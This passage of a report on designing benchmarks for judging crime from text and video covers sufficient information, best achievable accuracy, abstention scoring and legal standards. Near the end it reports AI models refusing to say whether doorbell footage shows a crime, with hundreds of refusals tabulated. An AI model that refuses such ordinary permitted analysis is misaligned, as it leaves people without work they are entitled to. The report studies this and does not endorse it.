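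A shift of 12 points reverses a majority only if the vote was already close. If the share of people who would break the rule rises from 42% in the original dilemma to 54% in the new version, the reference answer changes, but a rise from 10% to 22% leaves it the same. Missing context may matter outside close cases more often than this suggests, because Sauter and Schirmer deliberately kept the rewrites mild, with the same available actions and main outcomes. A fact like the neighbour's consent changes what the man did, so its effect is likely to be much larger.

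The emotional version raises a different problem, because it changes people's answers while adding little that a lawyer or most moral philosophers would call a new fact. This shift is the participants' error if the standard is a statute, but if the standard is a lay majority, it changes the reference answer, so the wording of a description needs as much care as its facts. The experiment also asked participants to choose an action, and people may react differently when judging what someone else has done.

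A model that agrees with people about a bare description may not agree with them about a fuller one. GPT-4o-Mini gave the same broad answer as the human group on 65% of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes-2.5, an older open model, did so on only 35%. Yet when emotional detail was added, the older model's answers shifted more like the human answers, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.50 for GPT-4o-Mini. With 20 dilemmas, the difference in correlation could easily be chance, but the results give no reason to assume that agreement on bare descriptions carries over to fuller ones.

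### When a description is sufficient

A case description contains *sufficient information* if no realistic fact left out of it would change the correct answer. The bicycle sentence doesn't contain sufficient information to judge whether there was a theft, because the neighbour could realistically have consented, and that would reverse the verdict.

The word "realistic" is necessary because one can always imagine a fact that would reverse a verdict, such as a hypnotist having controlled the man. If such possibilities counted, no description would be sufficient. A workable rule is to include the facts a careful investigator would ask about without special prompting. A police officer would ask whether the owner agreed, but would ask about hypnosis only if something suggested it. Benchmark builders will draw this line in different places, so they should publish their rule.

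Sufficiency also depends on the question. The bicycle sentence is sufficient for deciding whether the man moved the bicycle. If we add that he acted without permission and meant to return it in the morning, we can decide that he did not commit theft, but not whether he acted wrongly, because we don't know his reasons.

A case description needs fewer facts to show that somebody is innocent of an offence than to show that he is guilty. "She had asked him to take it" is enough to rule out theft, whereas a finding of theft needs every element of the offence. A benchmark builder who writes short descriptions may therefore put an explicit excuse in each innocent case and nothing comparable in the guilty ones. Judges can then score well by learning that no excuse means guilt, even though that is a poor rule for judging people outside the benchmark.

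A sufficient description of a theft might read: "In Leeds in 2026, a man loads his neighbour's bicycle into a van at night. He knows that it is hers and that she has not agreed. He plans to sell it the next day, and nobody is forcing him." A lawyer can decide whether this is theft without guessing. However, the description states the mental element, so it tests a judge's ability to apply the law but not to infer intent. To test inference, the builder could replace the statements about the man's mind with evidence, such as a message he sent a buyer that afternoon, promising the bicycle by morning and joking that its owner won't notice until Monday. Whether the description is then sufficient depends on how many innocent explanations the evidence leaves open.

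Descriptions of real events often omit facts needed to identify a crime. In *Garbage in, garbage out*, Simmons and Vasa (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could identify crimes from written descriptions of 168 surveillance videos. It had to choose one of 14 categories, 13 for crimes and other incidents and one for normal activity. One description omits who owned a silver car. In it, two people get out of a white car, one goes to the front wheel of the silver car, the other opens its bonnet, and they leave after 30 seconds. GPT-4 listed help with a mechanical problem, theft of parts, vandalism and theft of the car as possible explanations, and chose "Normal".

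GPT-4 chose the right category for 58.7% of the video descriptions written by people, but for between 7.1% and 11.4% of those written by software for the same videos. Random guessing would be right 7.1% of the time. Some of the software's descriptions were wrong, and others gave too little detail. Simmons and Vasa give the example of a caption about a man sitting on the ground next to a car, which leaves open whether he is repairing his own car or stealing from someone else's.

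Even the 58.7% may be too high, because the person who wrote the descriptions knew the correct categories. Simmons and Vasa acknowledge that this may have biased the wording, and that descriptions of busy scenes may include mainly the actions relevant to the crime. A stronger model might do better on the same texts, but it could not recover facts that the texts neither state nor imply.

### Best achievable accuracy

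The effect of missing facts on a score can be calculated. Suppose many different events fit the same description, and in a share *p* of them the reference answer is "wrongdoing". A judge who sees only the description can't tell these events apart. The formula for blind guessing therefore applies, with *p* in place of the base rate, and the expected accuracy of a judge who answers "wrongdoing" with probability *q* is

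(1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1).

If *p* is above one half, the expression rises with *q*, so the best policy is always to answer "wrongdoing", which gives an accuracy of *p*. If *p* is below one half, the best policy is never to answer "wrongdoing", which gives 1 − *p*. No judge can therefore expect to score more than

max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

The *best achievable accuracy* for a set of *N* cases is the mean of this quantity over the cases:

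(1/*N*) Σ max(*pᵢ*, 1 − *pᵢ*).

Suppose a benchmark uses the bicycle sentence for 100 real events, of which 70 were thefts and 30 were takings that the owner had authorised. The best achievable accuracy is 70%, which a judge reaches by calling all 100 men thieves. A judge who instead answers "theft" at random 70% of the time can expect only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If people and a model both score 70%, both look mediocre, although neither could be expected to do better.

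If the benchmark also has 100 cases with sufficient descriptions, where *p* is 0 or 1, its best achievable accuracy is the mean of 70% and 100%, or 85%. A model that scores 83% on this benchmark has made few avoidable errors. On a benchmark whose descriptions are all sufficient, the same score would mean that the model made avoidable errors in 17% of the cases.

The base rate alone isn't enough to calculate the ceiling. Suppose *p* is 0.9 for half of the cases and 0.1 for the other half. The base rate is then 50%, so always giving the same answer scores 50%, but a judge who reads the descriptions can reach 90%.

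In practice, nobody knows *p* exactly, and it depends on where the builder found the events. The bicycle sentence might have a *p* of 0.95 in a set drawn from police reports and 0.02 in one drawn from a removal company's records. A sensible judge can therefore score well below the ceiling. If only 20% of such events in ordinary life are thefts, but 70% of those in the benchmark are, a judge who relies on ordinary experience will always answer "not theft" and score 30%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Another judge who has noticed that benchmark questions about vans at night tend to involve criminals will score 70%, without necessarily knowing any more about theft.

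The ceiling applies to the exact text the judge sees. If the descriptions of the 70 thefts contain giveaway phrases that the other 30 lack, the descriptions are no longer identical, and a judge can score well above 70% without learning anything about consent. The ceiling also limits only the expected score, so a judge can beat it by luck on a small set. For ten bicycle events drawn at random, a judge that always answers "theft" has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of getting all ten right.

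### How the law handles partial information

Online platforms have to decide whether posts are illegal without holding a trial. Section 192 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, *Providers' judgements about the status of content*, sets out how they must do this from limited facts. A platform must consider all relevant information reasonably available to it, given its size and capacity and whether people or automated systems make the judgement. It must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including any mental elements, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. While the Act was still a bill, the UK government said in its *Fact sheet on changes to the illegal content duties* that platforms will often find it difficult to judge content without considering context.

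This threshold is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Ofcom accepts that in some cases a platform will probably never reach a firm conclusion about what a user was thinking, and says a reasonable inference is enough. It also says the result has no criminal implications for the user, so a platform that removes a post has not established that the user committed a crime.

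Ofcom's examples show that whether a post is illegal can depend on facts outside it. A message with threatening language may be an offence or a joke between friends. When somebody shares another user's post, the platform has to consider the sharer's state of mind, so the same content can be illegal when one person shares it and legal when another does. If a benchmark showed only the post, its judges would see identical content in cases with different correct answers. For each type of offence, the guidance lists the information that Ofcom considers reasonably available. Designers of a moderation benchmark could use these lists to decide what case descriptions should include.

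The European Union's Digital Services Act, which EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists as in force, sets out when a platform counts as knowing about illegal content. Anyone can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal, and the service must let them explain why and give the content's exact location. Under Article 16(3), in the Council of the European Union's text of the act, a notice gives the service "actual knowledge" if a diligent provider could identify the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination". A service that knows about illegal content and fails to act can lose its protection from liability.

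According to an introductory passage of the act, the notice must contain enough information to make the illegality clear. This is close to a sufficiency test, since an accusation alone doesn't count as knowledge. The service must still process an unclear notice and reach a diligent, non-arbitrary decision about it. The act sets a stricter test for "manifestly illegal" content, which must be evidently illegal to a layperson without substantive analysis.

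### Reasonable presumptions and settled answers

These laws support the objection that requiring sufficient information is unrealistic because people always judge from incomplete facts. Moderators, juries and neighbours all do this, and a benchmark that removed every uncertainty would test a skill that nobody uses. The objection is right about ordinary life, but it conflates two kinds of correct answer.

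A *reasonable presumption* is the best conclusion from the facts available so far, while a *settled answer* is one that no realistic further fact would reverse. A woman who sees a stranger loading her bicycle into a van can reasonably presume theft and call the police. If she later learns that her husband had sold it with her permission, then it was not theft, but her presumption was still reasonable. A benchmark can test either kind of answer, provided that its reference answers are of the same kind.

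The builder of a test of presumptions has to state the rule for drawing them and take the reference answers from that rule and the facts shown. The question "Are there reasonable grounds to infer that this post is illegal?" can have a correct answer even if nobody ever finds out what the user intended. The question "Do these facts prove theft beyond reasonable doubt?" can have one too, and for the bicycle sentence the answer is clearly no. The builder makes a mistake by showing judges only that sentence and then scoring them against what the man really did.

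Good presumptions come true more often than bad ones, so scoring against real outcomes over many cases is a fair test of forecasting, provided the researchers compare scores with the best achievable accuracy and not with 100%. But it rewards the wrong policy as a test of judgement about guilt. The top score on the bicycle benchmark goes to a judge who condemns 30 innocent men out of 100, whereas a criminal court that was only 70% sure of theft would have to acquit. Letting judges answer "cannot tell" removes some of the pressure to condemn on insufficient evidence, if the scoring gives them a reason to use that answer.

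## Testing a case description for missing information

The person who writes a case description will have trouble noticing what it lacks because they know the whole story. A sentence about a man loading a bicycle into a van reads to them like a theft. Other people have to look for the gaps. Raters can check the text for each fact the verdict requires. Separate groups can judge the case with and without the omitted facts. A writer can try to continue the story toward opposite verdicts, and judges can try to reach a verdict from a fragment that shouldn't be enough. A description can pass one of these tests and fail another.

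### Marking each required fact

The builder first lists the facts that the chosen standard requires. For theft, these are who owns the bicycle, whether she consented, what the man believed, whether he meant to keep it, and whether he has a defence. At least two raters then read the description separately, without seeing the reference answer, and mark each fact as *stated*, *inferable* or *absent*. For a stated fact, they copy the words that state it. For an inferable fact, they also write down the most likely way the inference could be wrong.

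If the raters agree that a fact is absent, the text very probably lacks it. A description that lacks even one element of the offence is insufficient for a finding of guilt. However, if a stated fact already rules out the offence, the remaining elements on the list don't need to be filled in.

Most disputes will be about the inferable facts, because an assumption feels like an inference to the person making it. What people can infer also depends on what they already know. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, gives the example of a study that reports 36% accuracy at detecting lies. Anyone can see that this is a poor result, but a specialist would doubt it, knowing that it is far below the usual range and that few mechanisms could produce it. Raters should therefore have roughly the background that the benchmark expects of its judges, since a property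 lawyer may infer things from a description that the participants in a user study can't.

AI models can do a related check automatically. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model with a question. They wanted to know whether wrong answers came from the model or from documents that didn't contain the answer. Their rule for inference is strict. A text that says Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born, but it would if it added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

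The researchers labelled 115 questions by hand according to whether the accompanying text was sufficient to answer them, then tested several automatic raters against these labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of the labels after seeing one worked example. A program that only searched the text for the correct answer agreed with 81%. The published precision and recall are consistent with Gemini passing 4 of 53 insufficient texts and rejecting 4 of 62 sufficient ones.

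The automatic rater is accurate enough for a first screening, but people need to check the descriptions it flags. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 descriptions, of which 50 are insufficient. At the same error rates, the rater would flag about 46 of the 50, along with about 61 of the 950 sufficient ones, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms. Current models probably do better on the original questions, but a benchmark builder would have to measure their error rate on criminal cases separately.

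### Why a plausible answer is not enough

*Sufficient Context* formally defines a text as sufficient for a question if the question has some plausible answer given the text. An answer is "plausible" if it is the right kind of answer, as a location is for a question about somebody's birthplace. This definition is too weak for judging guilt, because "yes" and "no" are both the right kind of answer to whether the man stole the bicycle, and both fit the sentence about the van. Read literally, the definition would count nearly every case description as sufficient.

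Joren and colleagues' examples are stricter than their definition. A text saying that Ali lives in Paris isn't sufficient to determine which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, because that leaves only one answer. A rater of case descriptions, human or automatic, should therefore ask whether a realistic further fact could reverse the verdict, rather than whether the text supports an answer.

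The definition doesn't mention the reference answer, so raters can apply it without knowing that answer. This feature is well worth keeping, because a rater who knows that the reference answer is "theft" will tend to find dishonesty in the word "night".

Joren and colleagues also found that leading models gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. This often remained true after the researchers removed the questions the model could answer with no text. So a judge's correct answer on a case is weak evidence that the description was sufficient, especially when the question is yes-or-no.

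### When the footage doesn't show the crime

For video, raters say whether the relevant act is visible. Many collections of crime footage have one label for each whole video, though a robbery may be visible for only ten seconds of a three-minute clip. If a benchmark shows judges single frames and gives each frame its video's label, most of the reference answers may refer to an act that the frame doesn't show.

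Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, measured how often a video's labelled activity is visually recognizable in individual frames from UCF-Crime, a well-known collection of surveillance videos. They sampled one frame per second from five videos in each of 13 categories, such as burglary, arson and shoplifting. The labelled activity was not recognizable in 3,567 of the 5,909 frames (60%). The models' disagreements with this record commonly involved ambiguous activity, people or objects blocking the view, events outside the picture, and frozen frames.

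Recording whether a person could recognize the activity in each frame changes which model looks best. Cavasin and colleagues asked four models whether each frame showed the crime in question. InstructBLIP answered yes for 95% of the frames in which the activity was recognizable and 82% of those in which it wasn't. Qwen2.5-VL did so for 25% and 6%. If every frame were given its video's label, "yes" would always be correct, and InstructBLIP would score about 87% and Qwen2.5-VL about 14%. Scoring against what a person could recognize reverses the order, with InstructBLIP getting about 48% of the frames right and Qwen2.5-VL about 67%. Neither score is impressive, since always answering no would get 60%.

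The researchers made the record themselves and knew each video's category. Someone who knows that a video shows shoplifting may recognize it in a frame where a newcomer would see only shopping, so 60% could be an underestimate. A builder can guard against this by mixing in frames from ordinary videos and not telling the raters which are which. A single frame can also be unclear when the whole video is clear, so the raters should see exactly what the judges will see, whether that is a frame or the whole video.

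### Comparing groups that see different amounts

Raters can say what information a text lacks, but not how much the missing information affects people's answers. To measure that effect, the builder randomly assigns participants to three groups that all answer the same question. One group judges the restricted view, another the full view, and the third the full view without the key facts. No participant should judge two versions of the same case, because people can't forget a fact once they have read it.

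If the full-view group scores much higher than the restricted-view group, the restricted view leaves out information that people need and can use. If both groups score equally low, the more likely causes are difficult cases, careless participants or wrong reference answers.

A lie-detection study shows both outcomes with real people. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, filmed 32 students who each described a school course as one they had liked or disliked. Beforehand, an instructor told each student that one of the two descriptions would let them leave at once, while the other would mean watching a clock for 15 more minutes. Half of the students had to lie to leave at once. All 32 gave the description that let them leave, so anybody who heard the instructions had almost perfect evidence of who was lying.

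| What the judges saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Description only, with sound | 58% |
| Description only, silent | 51% |
| Instructions only | 97% in both experiments that tested it |
| Instructions, then description with sound | 99% |
| Instructions, then silent description | 76% |

Judges who could see and hear the description improved from 58% to 99% once they also had the instructions, so their errors came almost entirely from missing information. Judges who had only the instructions scored 97%, but those who also watched a silent film scored 76%, even though they had the deciding fact. Bond and colleagues think the judges who watched the film trusted body language too much.

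Judges can therefore get mediocre scores even when the full view contains everything they need. If the full view is long, it makes sense to add a group of judges who see only the deciding fact. The incentive in this experiment was also unusually informative. Bond and colleagues contrast it with a murder trial, in which the defendant has a strong motive to deny the crime whether or not he committed it. So a type of fact that settles one set of cases can be nearly useless in another.

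An earlier series of experiments by Blair, Levine and Shaw, *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (2010), gave some judges background to the statements they were assessing, such as what people normally do in the situation or a preliminary investigation report on the crime a suspect was denying. Sanchez, in a later article on how people catch lies outside the laboratory, reports average accuracy of 57% for judges who saw only the speakers' behaviour and 75% for those who also had the background. The speakers behaved no differently in the two conditions, because "only contextual information was varied (except in Study 6)". Reid, which sells interrogation training and has an interest in the finding, quotes this from the researchers' own conclusion in *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010).

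The 18-point gain is good evidence that ordinary lie-detection tests withhold useful information. It doesn't show how much of the remaining 25-point shortfall comes from missing information, since the background may not have settled every case. Context didn't help in the first of these experiments. According to Bond and colleagues, judges in a later one improved only after the researchers motivated them and pointed out what information they had and what it meant. So if a full view brings no improvement, the builder should check that participants noticed the added fact before concluding that it was irrelevant. A simple question after the verdict, such as "Did the neighbour agree?", is enough.

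### Taking facts away

Removing the key facts from a case description tests whether people rely on the facts that its builder thinks are decisive. If people do as well without them, they were using something else, perhaps a giveaway phrase. Any cut also makes the text shorter and may make it harder to follow, so a control group should see the description with the key facts kept and an equal amount of irrelevant detail removed.

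*What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026) reports a test of this kind on an AI system that decided whether a clip needed a security operator's attention. The system cited the observations it based each decision on. Hiding those observations changed 49% of its decisions, while hiding random ones changed 0.6%.

In the same study, two annotators watched 120 different clips between them, mostly from films and online videos, and answered "Would a security operator need to look at this clip?" with yes, no or unsure. For each yes, they marked when the incident happened and whether they had used sight, sound or speech. They gave the same answer on 29 of the 30 clips that both of them watched, including two on which both were unsure. One of those two shows a dead whale bursting while somebody cuts it open.

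One annotator used sound or speech in 86% of the clips that they thought needed attention, and the other in 94%. A benchmark that converts such clips into silent frames thus removes evidence that people use, though they may not need it. The first annotator also used sight in every one of those clips, and adding the sound events to the AI system raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.012. Having a group judge the clips without sound would show whether people need it, but Mokhtari and colleagues didn't do this. Most of the sampled clips were also clear-cut, and one of the two annotators was an author who knew the design.

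Builders who don't know which facts to remove can look at what successful judges pay attention to. *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour* (Grant and Williams, 2011) describes an experiment in which 12 professional operators and 12 people without experience watched 24 short CCTV scenes. Half of the scenes led to an antisocial act, and participants had to predict which. An eye-tracker recorded where they looked. People who predicted accurately tended to look at the face or head of somebody who was alone, and at the bodies of people who were interacting. They were also good at working out which people in a scene belonged together.

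All participants saw the same scenes, so the study can't show that these details caused the better predictions. Perhaps better observers look in those places for other reasons. But the study does suggest which details to include in a description and then vary. For example, if two of three men near a car arrived together and keep looking at the third, a description that mentions only three men near a car omits information that successful observers seem to use.

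### Separating missing facts from poor judgement

Suppose a benchmark has 200 cases, half of which involve wrongdoing. The restricted view is sufficient in 100 cases and lacks the deciding fact in the other 100. Lawyers, students and a model each judge both views.

| Judges | Restricted view | Full view |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 70% | 90% |
| Students | 60% | 70% |
| Model | 70% | 75% |

The lawyers are right 90% of the time when they have the facts, and they guess when they don't. In the restricted view, they get 90 of the 100 sufficient cases right and 50 of the 100 others, which makes 140 out of 200. The students are right 70% of the time when they have the facts and also guess when they don't, so they get 70 + 50, or 120.

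The difference between the views is 20 points for the lawyers and only 10 for the students, although both groups were missing the same facts. Weak judges lose less when facts are missing because they would have wasted some of them. The difference therefore can't serve directly as a measure of how much is missing. Let *R* be a group's restricted-view score, *F* its full-view score, and *m* the share of cases that lack the deciding fact. If judges without the fact are right half the time, and the two kinds of case are equally hard once the facts are there, then

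*R* = (1 − *m*)*F* + *m*/2, and so *m* = (*F* − *R*) / (*F* − ½).

For the lawyers this gives 0.20/0.40, and for the students 0.10/0.20. Both equal one half, as they should. The rest of each group's errors, 10% for the lawyers and 30% for the students, remain when the facts are available, so they come from poor judgement or wrong reference answers.

The model ties with the lawyers in the restricted view, so anyone who saw only those results would conclude that it is as good as a lawyer. With the full facts it is 15 points behind. For the model, the formula gives *m* = 0.05/0.25, or one fifth, which can't be right, because the other two groups' scores give one half. If the model got 75 of the 100 sufficient cases right, it must have got 65 of the insufficient ones right to reach 140. Random guessing would get 65 or more out of 100 right only about 0.2% of the time. The model probably found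 a clue in the wording, or learned what benchmarks of this type usually count as guilty.

If 80% of the cases without the deciding fact are wrongdoing and judges always guess wrongdoing, 0.8 should replace the ½ in the formula. If the full-view score is close to the guessing rate, the division is unstable and the estimate of *m* is worthless. The *PRISON* user study had no full-view group, so nobody can split its participants' errors in this way.

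Liu, You and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Multimodal Situations with Insufficient Context and Abstaining from Baseless Predictions*, found that several popular benchmarks of questions about images included questions that the picture couldn't answer, such as why a boat is messy. To detect these automatically, they trained one model on the pictures alone and another that also received frames and captions from before and after the picture. If the second model was confidently right where the first was wrong and unsure, they labelled the picture as insufficient. The method takes little effort, but it misses cases in which the model without context confidently makes the same assumption as the person who wrote the reference answer. Someone building a benchmark about wrongdoing most needs to find those cases.

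### Adding facts in steps

Two views show that something is missing. To find the point at which a description becomes sufficient, one needs more than two. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, built four levels of context for each of 2,400 factual questions whose answers depend on several pieces of text. They called the levels C0 to C3. Applied to theft under English law, with each row adding to the one above, the levels might look like this:

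| Level | Text added | Was it theft? |
|---|---|---|
| C0, unsupported | A man parks a van near his neighbour's house at night. | Cannot tell |
| C1, partial | He loads her bicycle into the van. | Cannot tell |
| C2, minimally sufficient | He knows that it is hers and that she has not agreed. He plans to sell it, and nobody is forcing him. | Yes |
| C3, redundant | The van is white, and he bought it last year. | Yes |

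Sato and colleagues discarded a set of contexts if C0 or C1 revealed the answer, if C2 didn't support it, or if the extra material in C3 changed it. The last check needs particular care in criminal cases, because an apparently harmless addition can introduce a defence.

The preprint then measures *flip accuracy*, the share of questions for which a model begins to answer at C2 and not before. A model trained only on sufficient contexts answered at every level, so its flip accuracy was zero even though it never failed to answer when it should. The preprint's own training method reached 0.807, compared with 0.781 for an existing method. These results come from independent researchers testing one small model on short factual questions, so they are weak evidence about stronger models or about guilt. The design is easier to reuse. In a user study, the share of people who answer "theft" at C1 directly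 measures how many of them fill the gap with an assumption.

Video already has such levels because the evidence arrives over time. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) asked when a model has watched enough footage to answer.

They used existing timestamps to label a stretch of video as *ready* if it covered all the evidence for a particular question. Three raters also judged whether each of 900 sets of frames was enough to answer the question. Their judgements matched the timestamps only moderately, because the timestamps mark where an answer is visible, and people can sometimes answer earlier or need to see more. The model's accuracy was 17 to 37 percentage points higher on the sets that raters judged to be enough, depending on the evaluation. That supports asking people whether they have seen enough, even where timestamps are available.

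Whether a model has seen enough to answer depends on the question as much as on the footage. Ben-Ami and colleagues paired each stretch of video with two questions, and the frames contained the evidence for only one of them. The model answered 77.9% of questions correctly when the evidence was there and 63.9% when it wasn't, which is another reason not to treat a correct answer as proof that the information was sufficient. These questions were about everyday actions, and no amount of footage may be enough to answer a question about what somebody intended.

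### Writing two endings with opposite verdicts

The most direct way to prove that a description is insufficient is to add realistic facts to it, without changing its wording, so that the man is guilty in one version and innocent in another. This is easy for the bicycle sentence, since the neighbour may have known nothing about it or may have asked him to take the bicycle for repair.

Other people have to check the two completed cases. Lawyers who don't know the purpose of the pair judge each case under the named statute, and separate raters judge whether each story is realistic and consistent with the original text. If the verdicts differ and both stories pass the raters' check, the original description is insufficient by definition, even if every participant would have answered "theft". No survey of participants is necessary.

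Failing to find a pair proves much less than finding one, because the writer may have lacked imagination or knowledge of the law. Several writers should try, and the builder should report how many did and for how long. A language model can quickly draft dozens of completions, though people still have to reject the far-fetched ones. A successful pair also doesn't show how often each ending happens, which is needed to calculate the best achievable accuracy.

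Real footage can supply something close to such pairs. In *What happens next?*, Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues used 18 CCTV scenes that led to fights or vandalism and 18 others, matched as closely as possible, that led to no crime. They tested whether observers could predict the outcome, and at what point in the sequence. If two matched scenes look alike until the film stops, no observer can reliably tell which one ends in a fight. But matching is never perfect, so observers who succeed may be using a difference unrelated to the crime, such as camera quality.

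### Answering from a fragment

The builder can test for giveaways by showing people or models only a fragment that shouldn't settle the matter, such as the opening sentence, the title or the question without the description, and asking for a verdict. A simple classifier also works if the builder trains it on some of the cases and tests it on the rest. If the verdicts score higher than always giving the more common answer would, the fragment probably contains a giveaway.

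A score clearly above that level shows that the fragment predicts the reference answers in this set of cases. The text may still have been written carefully, because some types of claim succeed more often than others, as with the three-word phrases from employment tribunals that outscored two law students. Either way, a high score on the whole description is no longer good evidence that a judge weighed the facts. A low score on the fragment shows only that the judge tested could not predict the answers from it, and another judge or fragment might give a different result.

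Clues to the correct answer can lie outside the description. The file names in the violent-video collection contain the labels, so Mokhtari and colleagues showed the clips under random codes. Ben-Ami and colleagues found that timing could also reveal the answer. When they took all of their "not ready" examples from before the evidence appeared, a predictor that knew only the time separated ready from not ready with an AUC of 0.950. When they took examples from both before and after the evidence appeared, the AUC fell to 0.527, close to chance.

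They removed that giveaway by changing which examples they chose, and the same approach works for text. If a guilty case and an innocent case begin with the same sentence about a man, a van and a bicycle, nobody can do better than chance from that sentence alone. A pair of endings that proves a description insufficient can also complete it in two ways, giving two sufficient descriptions. The endings need to be similar in length and tone, or a judge may learn that the longer one is usually the excuse.

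## Allowing and scoring the answer "cannot tell"

Two people read that a man loads his neighbour's bicycle into a van at night, and a benchmark requires them to answer yes or no to whether he stole it. One is nearly sure he did. The other thinks there is too little information to tell, but picks "yes" because the only other option is "no". The benchmark records the same answer for both, so nobody can tell afterwards how many of its verdicts were guesses.

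A third option, "cannot tell", distinguishes these two people. Choosing it is called *abstention*. The option only helps if every judge gets it and the scoring makes it worth using.

### The same options for people and models

Suppose people and a model are equally good at judging 100 cases. Both are right 90% of the time on 60 of them and can only guess on the other 40. If the people may abstain, they skip those 40 and get 54 of 60 right, or 90%. If the model has to answer every case, it gets 54 right plus about 20 by guessing, or about 74%. The 16-point difference comes entirely from letting only the people abstain.

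The wording of the option matters too. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave short factual questions to twelve versions of small open language models. In one comparison, every prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. People may be less sensitive to wording, but a user study with a "cannot tell" button is still a different task from a prompt that mentions abstention only in passing.

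### Abstention, hedging and refusal

Models produce several kinds of reply that are neither "yes" nor "no", and a benchmark should not count them as one thing.

"Cannot tell, because the text doesn't say whether she agreed" is an abstention for lack of facts. "This could be theft, though there may be an innocent explanation" is a hedge, because it contains neither a verdict nor a claim that facts are missing. "I can't help with judging whether someone committed a crime" is a refusal on policy grounds, and would probably be the same if the description were complete.

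Evaluators should score an abstention as the rules specify. They can prevent most hedges by requiring one of three fixed answers, and can ask again when a reply doesn't fit. They should count refusals separately, since a refusal carries no information about the case. The nearest human equivalent of a refusal is a participant skipping a question or quitting the study.

### A penalty for wrong verdicts

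Let a correct verdict earn 1 point, a wrong one lose *c* points, and an abstention earn 0. A judge who thinks a verdict has probability *p* of being correct can expect

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points from giving it. This is more than zero when *p*(1 + *c*) is greater than *c*, so the judge should answer only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

At *c* = 3, the threshold is 75%. A judge who is 70% sure of theft can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points from answering "theft", and so should answer "cannot tell". *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4, which gives a threshold of 80%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets the threshold τ first, then awards 1 − τ for a correct answer and −τ for a wrong one. This is the same rule on a different scale, with *c* = τ/(1 − τ).

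Plain accuracy is the case *c* = 0, where guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. For yes-or-no questions, the penalty has to be greater than 1 before anyone has a reason to abstain, because the likelier answer always has a probability of at least one half.

Wrongly calling somebody a thief may be worse than wrongly clearing him, so the rule can penalize the two errors differently. If a false accusation loses 9 points and a false clearance loses 3, a judge should say "theft" when they put the probability of theft above 90%, "not theft" when they put it below 25%, and "cannot tell" in between. The builder has to choose the penalties before seeing any results and tell every judge what they are.

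Announcing a penalty doesn't guarantee that a judge will act on it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a model can be given the incentive without knowing how likely it is to succeed. In Moon's experiment, when the prompt included the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. So the extra line produced most of the abstentions, and the models were hardly weighing the risk. Even when Moon supplied the probability that a proposed answer was right, the threshold made little difference to whether the models gave that answer.

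Most of these models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon reports that four frontier models in an earlier study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that never answered would have. Running the same cases under two penalties is an easy check, for people as well as models. If the abstention rate doesn't change, the evaluator has measured a reaction to the instructions.

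Alternatively, evaluators can ask each judge for a verdict and a confidence level, then apply the threshold themselves. The confidence levels need correcting against cases with known answers, and the correction may not work on other material. When Moon corrected the models' self-assessments on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than offering "I abstain" as an option, and a correction learned on trivia is unlikely to do better on cases of theft.

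### Accuracy and the share answered

Once judges can abstain, one percentage no longer describes their performance. A judge who answers only the easiest case in a hundred and gets it right has an accuracy of 100%. The evaluator has to report the accuracy on answered cases, *a*, together with the share of cases answered, *s* (often called *coverage*). The mean score per case follows from the two:

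*s*(1 + *c*)(*a* − *c*/(1 + *c*)).

Suppose lawyers answer half of the cases with 95% accuracy, and a model answers 90% of them with 85% accuracy. At *c* = 3 the lawyers score 0.40 and the model 0.36. At *c* = 1 the lawyers score 0.45 and the model 0.63. Neither ranking is the true one, because the model gives both more correct and more wrong verdicts, and *c* sets how much the wrong ones count. Readers who have both *a* and *s* can apply their own penalty.

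The penalty also changes the best policy for cases that lack the deciding fact. Of the 100 bicycle events described earlier, 70 were thefts, so under plain accuracy the best policy was to call all 100 men thieves. At *c* = 3, that policy scores 70 − 90 = −20 points, while always answering "cannot tell" scores 0.

### The Ring doorbell study

A study of home surveillance footage shows how much the results depend on how one treats replies that aren't verdicts. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) used 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras had posted publicly in 2019. Each was under a minute long and showed one person. The study gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all since superseded, up to ten still frames per video.

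The prompt said the frames showed an unfamiliar person near someone's home. It then asked either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?" and told the model to answer yes or no and give a reason. With three runs per video, each model produced 2,784 replies to each question.

| Model and question | Yes | No | Ambiguous | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, crime | 10 | 1,992 | 0 | 782 |
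| Gemini, crime | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 0 |
| Claude, crime | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 0 |
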